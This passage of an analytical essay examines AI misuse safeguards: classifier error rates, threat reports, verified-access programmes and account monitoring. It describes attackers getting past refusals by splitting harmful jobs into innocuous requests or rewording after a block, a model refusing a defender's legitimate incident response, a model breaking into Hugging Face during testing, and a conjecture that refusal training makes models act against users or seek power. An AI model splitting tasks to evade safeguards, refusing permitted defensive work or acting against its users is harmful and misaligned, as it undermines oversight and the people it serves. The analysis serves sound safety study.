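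| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |

The three models are about equally good at finding flaws, but the Mythos models are better at exploiting them. Letting Fable find flaws therefore seems to give attackers little they couldn't get from Opus 5, at least for the kinds of flaws in this test. They would gain more, however, if Fable could also write exploits.

In June, a method of getting Fable to identify flaws had contributed to the model's suspension for over two weeks, and Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the method before the model returned. If the flaws in Amazon's report were in source code, which Anthropic doesn't specify, Fable 5.1 would now be allowed to find many of the same ones without a jailbreak. Anthropic had changed its judgement about which error was worse, although the harm in the request was the same.

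The classifier itself also appears to have improved. Anthropic took a sample of security-related conversations and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, such as writing secure code, fixing known flaws and responding to attacks. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5 had, though still more than Opus 5. Both policies permit this work, so the changed rule on finding flaws can't explain the drop.

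The trade-off also depends on how many attacks the safeguards miss. On Anthropic's own collection of harmful requests, Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate this evaluation", meaning they flagged all or nearly all of them. Anthropic also had an AI attacker try to complete tasks such as stealing data or encrypting a victim's files. The attacker could call Fable up to 400 times and return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5 did. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak, but some obtained working exploits by splitting the job into permitted requests and having a weaker model assemble the pieces.

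These results suggest that Anthropic reduced false alarms on defensive work without making the safeguards noticeably easier to beat. That improves the trade-off curve and counts against a rigid version of claim (b), in which a developer can reduce one error only by increasing the other. But a test that a classifier already passes almost perfectly can't reveal a small rise in missed attacks. Anthropic also chose the harmful requests, which may differ from those real attackers would make.

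### Both error rates, for the model alone

Anthropic does publish both error rates for the underlying model, without the classifiers. It sent clearly harmful and clearly benign requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. It ran the test both with and without the system prompt of its Claude.ai website, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation there:

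| Model and setting | Harmful requests it helped with | Benign requests it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, no system prompt | 3.06% | 0.01% |
| Fable 5.1, no system prompt | 5.33% | 0% |
| Fable 5, Claude.ai | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1, Claude.ai | 0.47% | 0.34% |

The instructions changed how both models traded off helping with harmful requests against refusing benign ones. With them, Fable 5.1 helped with far fewer harmful requests and refused slightly more benign ones. On Claude.ai, it made about as many errors on harmful requests as Fable 5 but refused 0.34% of benign ones instead of 0.59%, which is a better trade-off. Without the instructions, Fable 5.1 helped with more harmful requests than Fable 5, and it had little room to improve on benign ones because Fable 5 already refused almost none.

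Without the instructions, Fable 5.1 also helped with more harmful requests than Opus 5 did, and Anthropic attributes most of that gap to requests about illegal drugs. In one case the model wouldn't name an injection dose but explained in detail how to inject more safely, which counted as harmful under the strict grading. A doctor who works with drug users might well consider this response correct. The rates therefore depend on Anthropic's policy as well as the model, and they measure responses to straightforward requests, which are the easiest to classify.

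### The prediction about bioengineering

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that a developer who wanted to be sure a model couldn't help a terrorist make a pathogen would have to make it refuse all bioengineering questions. Two years later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all of biology blocked. It gave similar reasoning in August, writing that skilled attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research and that some legitimate research requires dangerous material. Scientists grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, for example, and they developed a common blood-pressure drug from snake venom.

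So their prediction described the launch well, and it still describes most of what professional biologists experience. The prediction concerned questions about growing cells and handling viruses. These are largely research questions, which Fable still passes to a weaker model.

The block affected other users less than the comparison with general-purpose computers suggested. Although it covered nearly all of biology, the model still worked normally in over 95% of sessions, because a general-purpose model has so many other uses. Refusing to help with any emails would spoil a chatbot for almost everybody, but refusing biology questions is a serious loss mainly for people who work in biology or medicine, or who have questions about their health. Falling back to Opus reduced even that loss, since an answer from Opus is usually much better than none.

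Anthropic also didn't have to keep the whole field blocked. Within two months it could separate most everyday questions from research without checking who was asking. Everyday questions were a natural place to start, because a terrorist gains very little from an explanation of a blood test. Questions whose answers can help either a vaccine researcher or an attacker remained blocked, and for those Anthropic turned to verifying the researchers.

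Nobody has tried the equivalent with phishing. Anthropic's list of prohibited uses includes phishing that delivers malware, but its cybersecurity classifiers don't cover scams that involve no malware. The email in Narayanan and Kapoor's example could be used for either.

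## Reports of real misuse and trials of what users gain

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, much real misuse should look like ordinary use. In 2024 they complained that developers published too little for anyone to judge how well monitoring worked. Since then, companies have released more threat reports, which describe accounts they have banned and what their users were doing. All the cases below come from Anthropic, so they may not be typical of other developers' users.

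These reports have a bias that affects this prediction in particular, because a company can report only the misuse it detects, and misuse that looks ordinary is the hardest to detect. A criminal who asked Claude for one polite email about a deadline is unlikely to appear in any report. Anthropic also decides which cases to publish, and it benefits from appearing vigilant. It writes that the cases in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. Threat reports can therefore show that a kind of misuse happens, but not how common it is.

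### What banned users asked for

The largest collection is about hacking. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques:

| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
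| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between computers inside a network | 6.5% |

This doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction, although a request for malware doesn't look like ordinary use. The researchers chose these accounts because they had enough detail to identify the techniques, which probably favours people who were open about what they wanted. Investigators also based the labels on each account's activity as a whole. A program that collects files from a computer could be part of a backup tool, and the investigators may have learned its purpose from something the user wrote a week later.

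The study doesn't give a refusal rate or estimate how many requests looked malicious by themselves. But it is hard to believe that two thirds of these people got help with malware without ever asking for anything suspicious. Much of the hacking that Anthropic detects is probably easier to recognise than the phishing email.

Cases outside hacking are often closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Anthropic describes a person in Kenya who had Claude write political posts in batches of 50, many of them praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The posts had to read like spontaneous comments from the public. The person also used the same template, word for word, to advertise shops. The instruction to sound spontaneous suggests misuse, but marketers give it too, so a model that refused the political posts would have to either refuse the advertisements as well or make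 a judgement about Kenyan politics.

Other people used Claude for everyday newsroom work. An employee of a Russian state broadcaster had it write captions, headlines and voice-over scripts, while a French advertising agency had it rewrite real news stories for about 70 fake news sites. Unlike the propagandist in *AI safety is not a model property*, who asks only for accurate summaries, these users also asked for a political slant. But newspapers publish slanted articles every day, and the more serious deception was about who had written these articles.

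A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, to buy goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic calls such requests "individually mundane". But the manager also used the same account to have Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls, which gave the context missing from the other requests.

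Missing context doesn't explain every failure. Someone in Bangladesh ran a program called "fake_news_3.py", which had Claude invent at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories supporting a political party. A model can largely tell from the text of a request that it asks for invented news about real politicians, so this looks like an ordinary failure to refuse.

Anthropic describes whole operations, not individual requests, so it is hard to say how much of this was translation, routine programming or other work that any policy would permit. An earlier Anthropic report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), covers a similar mixture. It includes ransomware, which a model should be able to recognise, sold by a criminal with only basic coding skills, and a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud. Someone who gets a programming job under a false name may need only programming help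 from a model.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and described it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The group had about 30 targets, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

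The group's own software kept track of each attack as a whole, split it into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate copies of Claude. According to Anthropic, each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also misrepresented their purpose.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

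This closely resembles the automated attack that Narayanan and Kapoor described in 2025, but missing context only partly explains it. Claude also created a hidden user account on a victim's system and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, which looks much more suspicious than writing an email. A professional security tester might do some of these things with the owner's permission, and Claude couldn't check whether the owner had given it.

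Anthropic could see more than any one copy of Claude could, and it eventually detected the group's sustained activity. Claude's mistakes also hindered the group. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

### What Claude refused, and what users did next

Anthropic's September report describes an Iranian hacker who was developing malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten of the hacker's openly malicious requests, but it refused less consistently when the hacker split the work into smaller tasks, many of them ordinary web development.

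Similarly, Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two Iranian surveillance units, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the ban didn't stop the system because it runs on the service's own computers with a different model.

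Anthropic sometimes describes what happened after a refusal or a block:

| User | What the safeguards stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants | The user attributed the claims to anonymous sources |
| Seller of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia | Parts of a defamatory dossier | The user negotiated milder wording |
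| Chinese police academy student | A report on suppressing unrest | The user asked again and got guidance that named ten private citizens |
| Platform serving virologists | Help with a proposal to enhance the chikungunya virus | The platform sent such requests to other companies' models |
| Bird-flu researcher | High-risk work on the stronger Claude models | The researcher used weaker Claude models |
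| Rocket builders in Yemen | Many requests for guidance software | The group hid its aims, got some help and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |

The table mostly contains people who persisted, so it isn't good evidence that refusals hardly ever work. Somebody who gave up after the first refusal wouldn't have gone on to run a notable operation, and Anthropic would have had little reason to write about them.

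Some of the refusals also left these people with less than they wanted. A story based on anonymous sources is less likely to get a particular person arrested than a story that names him. Anthropic estimates that the bird-flu researcher got limited, mainly clerical help from models that can't do expert-level biology.

The biology cases are difficult to classify even with the whole account. Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists meant any harm, and their work could lead to vaccines. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application about how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen its defences.

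Anthropic adds that openly stated malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user, since a sophisticated one can make the work look beneficial. If so, refusals that depend on recognisable malice mostly stop less capable people. Such refusals still have some value, particularly if less capable people gain the most from a model. Data on hacking suggests that they may gain a lot. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The evidence is weak because it doesn't include what the same people could have done without Claude.

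### Marginal risk

Even a complete record of refusals wouldn't show how much harm they prevented. Suppose criminals send 10 million phishing emails with a new model and would have sent 8 million without it. If email scanners stop 99% in either case, the model adds 20,000 emails that reach an inbox. Counting all the emails the model wrote would greatly overstate its effect.

This is the idea behind the marginal-risk framework that Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and many colleagues published in 2024, which also accounts for existing defences, such as the email scanners. According to the summary of the results in *AI safety is not a model property*, open models added little cybersecurity risk through automated searches for software flaws, but they added substantial risk of intimate images being made without consent.

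The different verdicts are plausible because a defender can run the same search and repair the flaw before anyone exploits it, while the subject of a fake intimate image has nothing comparable to repair. But the cybersecurity verdict is from early 2024. Mythos 5 can turn most of the Firefox crashes in Anthropic's test into working attacks, so somebody would have to redo that assessment for current models.

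Recent threat reports suggest that AI now adds to the risk of hacking mostly by saving labour. Anthropic writes that none of the attacks in its September report depended on an entirely new technique, but one person could do more than before. A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and got inside at least 14 of them. Anthropic thinks such campaigns would previously have needed a team. That seems reasonable, but it is based on Anthropic's impression of earlier attacks, without a control group.

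Guru and colleagues also report that the share of banned hackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. They accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. Their score adds together the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so an attacker can score highly without having harmed anyone. Defenders can use the score to decide whom to worry about, but it doesn't measure marginal risk.

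Claude often seems to have added little to the harm from propaganda. The French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, most of which got little visible response. The operations with the widest genuine reach already had a state broadcaster to distribute their work. Claude made the text easier to produce, but most of these operations were limited by the size of their audience.

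Narayanan and Kapoor cited research in which true but misleading posts had 50 times as much effect on vaccine hesitancy as false ones. They don't specify in their essay whether this compares individual posts or the total effect of all posts of each kind. The total seems more likely. In that case, much of the difference could come from the misleading posts reaching far more people, and a single false post might still be at least as persuasive as a misleading one.

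The total matters more for their argument. If false posts cause only a fiftieth as much harm as misleading ones, a model that refused to write anything false would leave most of the harm in place. But the figure describes what people saw on social media and doesn't measure how much a model adds to either kind of post. A propagandist who can already find plenty of misleading true stories may not need a model to summarise them.

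### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, researchers have measured marginal risk directly, at least for beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, which the AI companies support, but the funders had no authority over the design.

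The participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working alone on tasks that modelled how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence. The core steps were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus, which was harmless. The participants received goals but no instructions and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
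|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences is statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes no effect and even a small negative one. But the AI group got slightly further on average, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

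The participants' accounts help explain why the models didn't do more. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. The models also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals, and a beginner couldn't easily notice these errors. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it increasingly thought it would have helped them.

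The result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the laboratory work is harder than finding the information, since 94% of the participants failed to complete the core sequence with or without AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor also emphasised the difficulty of obtaining a laboratory and materials. Hong and colleagues supplied both, so the trial didn't test whether a model would help somebody obtain them.

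The trial also can't show that the models were useless. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A modest effect could still matter, because making a catastrophic attack 1.4 times as likely would be a serious harm even if the original probability was tiny. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case, since newer models and more practised users could do better.

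### Novices in 2025 and experts in 2026

A year after the trial began, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is compatible with the trial's findings, because Anthropic's judgment concerned a much newer model and people with far more skill and equipment. Anthropic says its 2025 models, some of which Hong's participants used, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give that assurance for current models.

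Experts may also gain more than beginners from the same model. Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert can recognise a wrong answer and knows what to ask next. If so, a trial with novices might underestimate the danger from a state weapons programme but still be a good guide to the danger from an angry student.

However, Anthropic's conclusion is a judgement about what might happen, and the trial gives some reason to distrust such predictions. When Hong and colleagues planned it, they assumed that 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the internet group would complete the core sequence. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 27% and 12%. Both sets of predictions were far too high for both groups, and both put the AI group's success rate at more than double the internet group's. The models had done very well on written biology tests, but those results were a poor guide to what a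 beginner could do in a laboratory. Written tests may be a better guide for experts, who already have the manual skills, but nobody has tested this in a trial of this size.

### The missing comparison

None of this evidence measures how much harm refusals prevent. Hong and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers, so they compared relatively unguarded models with the internet. If the models gave novices little help in 2025, refusing to help those novices couldn't have prevented much harm. The threat reports describe people using models with safeguards, but not what the same people would have done without the safeguards.

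A better trial would give three groups the same goal. One group would have only the internet, one would have a model with its safeguards, and one would have the same model without safeguards. The second group would also need to be free to try other companies' models, as the virologists' platform allowed.

Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the core sequence is that AI made completion 1.32 times as likely, which would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 8.7%. By a rough calculation, a trial would need around 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A trial with easier tasks would need fewer people, but the tasks would be less like making a weapon.

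Companies could learn something more cheaply by recording what people do after a refusal. A company can see when someone rewords the request, but if they stop asking, it can't tell whether they have given up or gone to a competitor. To find out, developers would have to compare their records. They already do this occasionally. For example, Anthropic found the Kenyan account after OpenAI told it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform.

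## What refusal training can do alone and what it needs from outside the model

How much a refusal can achieve depends on whether the text of a request reveals the harm, and on how bad the harm could be. That gives three groups of requests, which need different safeguards:

| Kind of request | Example | What refusal training can do alone | Safeguard that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful whoever asks | Child sexual abuse material | Refuse everyone and wrong nobody | Refusal training, with a classifier behind it |
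| Dual-use, with rare but extreme harm | Which features of a virus's surface proteins do human antibodies recognise? | Refuse everyone, including vaccine researchers | Refusal by default, with access for verified researchers |
| Dual-use, with common but moderate harm | An email about an urgent deadline | Almost nothing, unless it also refuses ordinary users | Account monitoring and downstream defences |

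For child sexual abuse material, the remaining problem is jailbreaks. The output itself is harmful, so a classifier can catch some of what the model fails to refuse.

A vaccine researcher needs the answer to the question about antibodies, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. If the possible harm is large enough, the threshold rule favours refusing both, so the researcher needs a way to prove who she is.

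The threshold rule favours answering the email request, so phishing has to be stopped later, when the company can review everything the account has done or when the message reaches an email filter.

Hacking doesn't fit neatly into any of the groups. People who test networks for a living routinely write exploits, and misuse can harm anything from one shop's website to a power grid. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* calls it a major challenge to make cybersecurity safeguards both strong and precise enough. This is also the field in which AI companies have done the most to check who their users are.

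### Wybitul's proposal for verified access

Evžen Wybitul of ETH Zurich explains in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* how a developer could refuse sensitive requests by default and open them to verified users. The proposal has four steps:

1. Experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories. They divide a broad topic, such as growing a dangerous pathogen, into parts such as buying materials, growing the organism, purifying it and running the specialised equipment. They then judge how often each part serves harmless and harmful purposes.
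2. The developer sets a credential for each category. In Wybitul's example, anyone can get basic biology, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.
3. While the model writes an answer, the system works out which category the answer belongs to and looks up whether the user has the credential.
4. If she doesn't, the response depends on how sure the system is. When it is confident, it refuses and tells her which credential she needs. When it is unsure, it might let the model finish, keep a more detailed log and review the answer before she receives it.

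A one-time identity check costs less than $2 per user. It gives investigators a record, which might deter some people, but it can't show what a user intends. If an attacker split a harmful task into ordinary-looking questions, many of those questions would still require a credential.

If a developer asks users for verification only where the model would otherwise have refused, no legitimate user is worse off, since she can still accept the refusal. Wybitul thinks this needn't reduce safety either, if the checks are strict enough. But stopping an attacker who splits a harmful request into smaller questions means restricting answers that the model now gives to everyone, which leaves legitimate users worse off.

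Wybitul estimated this burden by imagining a very crude system that demands verification for every question about pathogens. He used a dataset of a million Claude.ai conversations that Anthropic had grouped by topic, and added up the conversations in topics whose names contained fragments such as "virus", "genom" or "infect". These were 0.85% of the total. A similar count for all of biology gave 2.98%.

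The estimate is rough. The fragments included "neuro" and "immune", so some of these conversations probably had nothing to do with pathogens. The data also came only from free and Pro accounts, which leaves out any drug company that uses Claude through the API. A small average can again hide a heavy burden on a few people, because a virologist might need a credential for nearly everything she asks. But she would have to get it only once, whereas a classifier can interrupt her every day.

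Wybitul acknowledges two other drawbacks. The system links people's real names to their sensitive questions, so it could expose them to surveillance or leaks. It could also exclude legitimate researchers in countries that don't issue the required certificate. He suggests that developers approve these researchers by hand until there is a better arrangement.

A biosafety certificate is also better evidence of competence than of good judgement. The virologists whose platform sent Claude a request for help enhancing the chikungunya virus might well have qualified for one. In the threshold rule, credentials lower the probability that a request is harmful, but not to zero.

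### The access programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies now run programmes like this for cybersecurity. Anthropic announced the current version of its own on October 6, 2026. It absorbed Project Glasswing, which had given selected organisations access to Mythos so that they could look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten multistage hacking challenges under different settings:

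| Level | Who can apply | What it opens | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | – | Code review, fixing known flaws | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | 0 of 50 | 34 |
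| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems, for up to 25 users | The same work on systems such as power grids | Not reported | Not reported |

The Red Team result of 68% is practically the same as the model's 67.6% with no safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The model and the challenges were the same each time, and only the access level differed. A company with information about its users can therefore treat identical requests differently, which no rule based only on the text can do.

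But the test measured the safeguards' settings and didn't check whether the people with Red Team Access should have it. The four successes under Defense Access are also slightly worrying, because an individual can get that level with a paid subscription, a description of their security work and an identity check that may include a selfie.

Red Team Access requires much more. A testing firm must show either a recognised accreditation or similar evidence, or a year-old business registration, at least two certified testers and a recent example of its work. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Claude still can't check whether testing a particular target was approved, but the claim now comes from a registered company that would lose its access if it lied.

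Applicants must also have background checks, devices that the company controls and logins that resist phishing. These rules make sense because a criminal who stole a verified account would get its privileges. Some uses are forbidden at every level, including extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with an automated identity check. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI added tiers that April. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and has two levels. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis and checking patches, and Daybreak Red adds advanced security assessments and controlled research on vulnerabilities.

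Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan and a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they must also pass a government ID check and a customer check like those banks carry out. The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards under Blue, so an independent researcher can get fewer refusals only from older models.

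Verification can also go wrong. OpenAI says a technical fault in its process led it to remove access from some individual users, who had to reapply with no guarantee of regaining it. Approved users of either company's models still run into some refusals.

Part of the reason may be that trained refusals are hard to switch off for one customer. OpenAI distinguishes between refusals by the model itself and messages from the surrounding system that block or reroute a request. A company can turn off a classifier for a verified user without changing the model, which is how Fable and Mythos can share the same weights. Wybitul notes that developers could in theory train a model to use verified information about the user, but he expects the result to be harder to inspect and modify. Refusal training is therefore better suited to content that nobody should get than to content that some people should.

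### Access for biologists, and who decides

The biology programmes are newer and smaller. Anthropic's programme lets life scientists use Mythos with safeguards that allow professional research, while the model's other safeguards stay on. Anthropic and the US government enrolled the first participants together. In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* asks applicants for a verifiable identity, an affiliation and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. The company's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* limits access to select institutions with service agreements and acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

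Wybitul worried about scientists who can't get a biosafety certificate, but nationality and employer have mattered at least as much in practice. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. In June 2026, OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at President Trump's request, according to the Winnipeg Free Press (*OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). A government that helps decide who is trustworthy can use that power for reasons unrelated to misuse, such as trade or foreign policy.

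Most of the published results are about benefits. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because the data comes from a survey of only some partners. In describing their programmes, the companies don't say how many applicants they have approved or how many approved users they have caught abusing the access. Outsiders especially need the second number to judge whether the vetting works.

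### What a whole account reveals

In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a blog post about blocked security requests, Helton compares verified access to banks' legal duty to verify who is behind every account. Banks must also monitor what customers do after they open an account, and AI companies can do the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for reviewing whole accounts rests on having many requests to go on, and a little arithmetic shows how much this can help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one account in 10,000 belongs to a phishing gang, and that each of the gang's requests has some feature that is twice as common among phishers as among other users. If every request is independent evidence, then

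$$\text{odds after } n \text{ requests}=\text{odds before}\times 2^n$$

After one request, the probability that the account belongs to the gang is about 0.02%, which is far too low to justify refusing. The probability rises to about 9% after ten requests and about 99% after twenty.

A real monitor learns more slowly because real requests aren't independent. A marketing department that writes one urgent email will probably write twenty. But a series can also contain a pattern that no single request has. The marketing department writes on behalf of the same company each time, while the gang may pretend to be a different bank every day.

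An attacker can respond by using many accounts. According to Anthropic, companies that distil its models often use thousands of fake accounts. Verifying identities makes each account more expensive, so verification and monitoring work better together.

Monitoring usually catches people after they have received some help. That is tolerable for phishing, where banning a gang after twenty emails may prevent the next million. Monitoring is much less reassuring against someone working on a pathogen, who might need only a few answers.

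A company also can't review requests it hasn't kept. The 30-day retention that began in June is still the default for Mythos models in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, except for some customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store nothing. Anthropic has developed an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, for businesses that don't want it to hold their data. The customer stores the requests and answers on cloud systems it controls, and automated monitoring runs there.

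The customer's own staff normally review whatever the monitor flags. This should work well against a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen login. But if the customer itself is the attacker, the reviewers work for the attacker, and only the automated monitoring is left.

### Email filters, patches and their costs

Downstream defences don't require anyone to identify the attacker or know whether he used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *AI safety is not a model property* that email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses have improved over a couple of decades. Email providers and employers pay for most of these defences, and presumably pass some of the cost on to their customers.

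Other downstream burdens fall on everyone. Because any video could now be AI-generated, Narayanan and Kapoor write, people can no longer treat realism as a sign of authenticity and must change how they judge what they see. They mention the principle of the least-cost avoider, which assigns responsibility for preventing a harm to whoever can do so at the lowest cost. For a phishing email, that may be the email provider, which can inspect the link. For hidden flaws in widely used software, a developer with a powerful model may be able to find them at lower cost than anyone else.

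Flaws also have to be fixed once they are found. Glasswing's partners and Anthropic together reported over 134,000 flaws, but Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches released so far, or about one for every 14 flaws. The share of flaws fixed may be higher than this suggests, because one patch can fix several flaws and the survey behind these figures was incomplete. Even so, AI seems to have made flaws much quicker to find than to fix, and people still have to install the patches before they are protected.

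Anthropic has offered $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. Claude can write patches as well as find flaws, but the maintainers, often volunteers, have to decide whether a patch is safe to include, and the credits don't pay for their time.

### Defenders who lose help

Refusals can also weaken these defences. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's security research group, Talos, describes how models that refuse legitimate work hinder security teams. Its main example is from July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, during testing. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which delayed its response.

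Bianco points out that most organisations couldn't have switched so quickly, whereas attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse. He adds that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders increasingly put up with restrictions without getting a better model in return. He wants security teams to measure how often their models refuse and have a fallback ready, or to use a model that won't refuse.

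Verified access partly addresses this complaint. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which is too slow during an attack but fine for a team that applies beforehand. Verified access doesn't help a small company that has no security team and never thought of applying.

Attackers probably do lose something by using open models. *Plural AI* (Naam, 2026), an interview, reports that many current attacks come from people who jailbreak closed commercial models, not from open-weight ones. Naam argues for broad access to AI because it helps defenders, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the value of restrictions. Attackers would be unlikely to take the trouble to jailbreak closed models if open ones were just as useful to them. Their success shows that the safeguards can be bypassed, but also that the safeguards make some attackers work for access they would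 otherwise get without that effort.

### Campos's conjecture

Siméon Campos, who writes on the forum LessWrong as simeon_c, suggests in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* (2026) that strong refusal training may make models dangerous in their own right. He wrote the post in November of that year, after an AI system had in effect told his cofounder that it wouldn't obey him.

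He starts from how hard today's models are to jailbreak, arguing that no human could withstand the persistent and sophisticated manipulation that developers train them to resist. He thinks this training makes a model something like paranoid about anything close to a forbidden topic, so that around those topics it acts against its user or tries to gain power. He also suspects, with less confidence, that an outside filter could have a similar effect on an AI agent, because the filter ends the agent's run when it triggers.

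This is a conjecture, and Campos asks for three kinds of evidence:

- **Distance from the topic.** Researchers would write a series of tasks that range from nearly hacking to nothing like it, and measure how often a model misbehaves in each. Campos predicts a steep rise near hacking.
- **The source of attacks.** OpenAI and Anthropic would each estimate what share of recent serious cyberattacks used their models, and double it to approximate the share for all closed models. If the result is over half, Campos would remove the cybersecurity safeguards that developers train into the model.
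- **Combinations of safeguards.** Researchers would compare models with stronger and weaker trained refusals, each with filters from none to very strict, and measure misbehaviour in every combination.

Comparing combinations would be the most informative. Models might misbehave more on hacking tasks for reasons other than refusal training, for instance because those tasks give them tools and reward them for breaking into things. Only a comparison with less restricted models could separate the effects of these other factors from the effect of refusal training.

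The count of attacks would be much harder to interpret because it includes attacks that got past the safeguards but not those they prevented. A share above half therefore wouldn't show whether removing the safeguards would make things worse. The doubling also depends on the assumptions that the two companies' models contribute about equally and that no other closed model matters.

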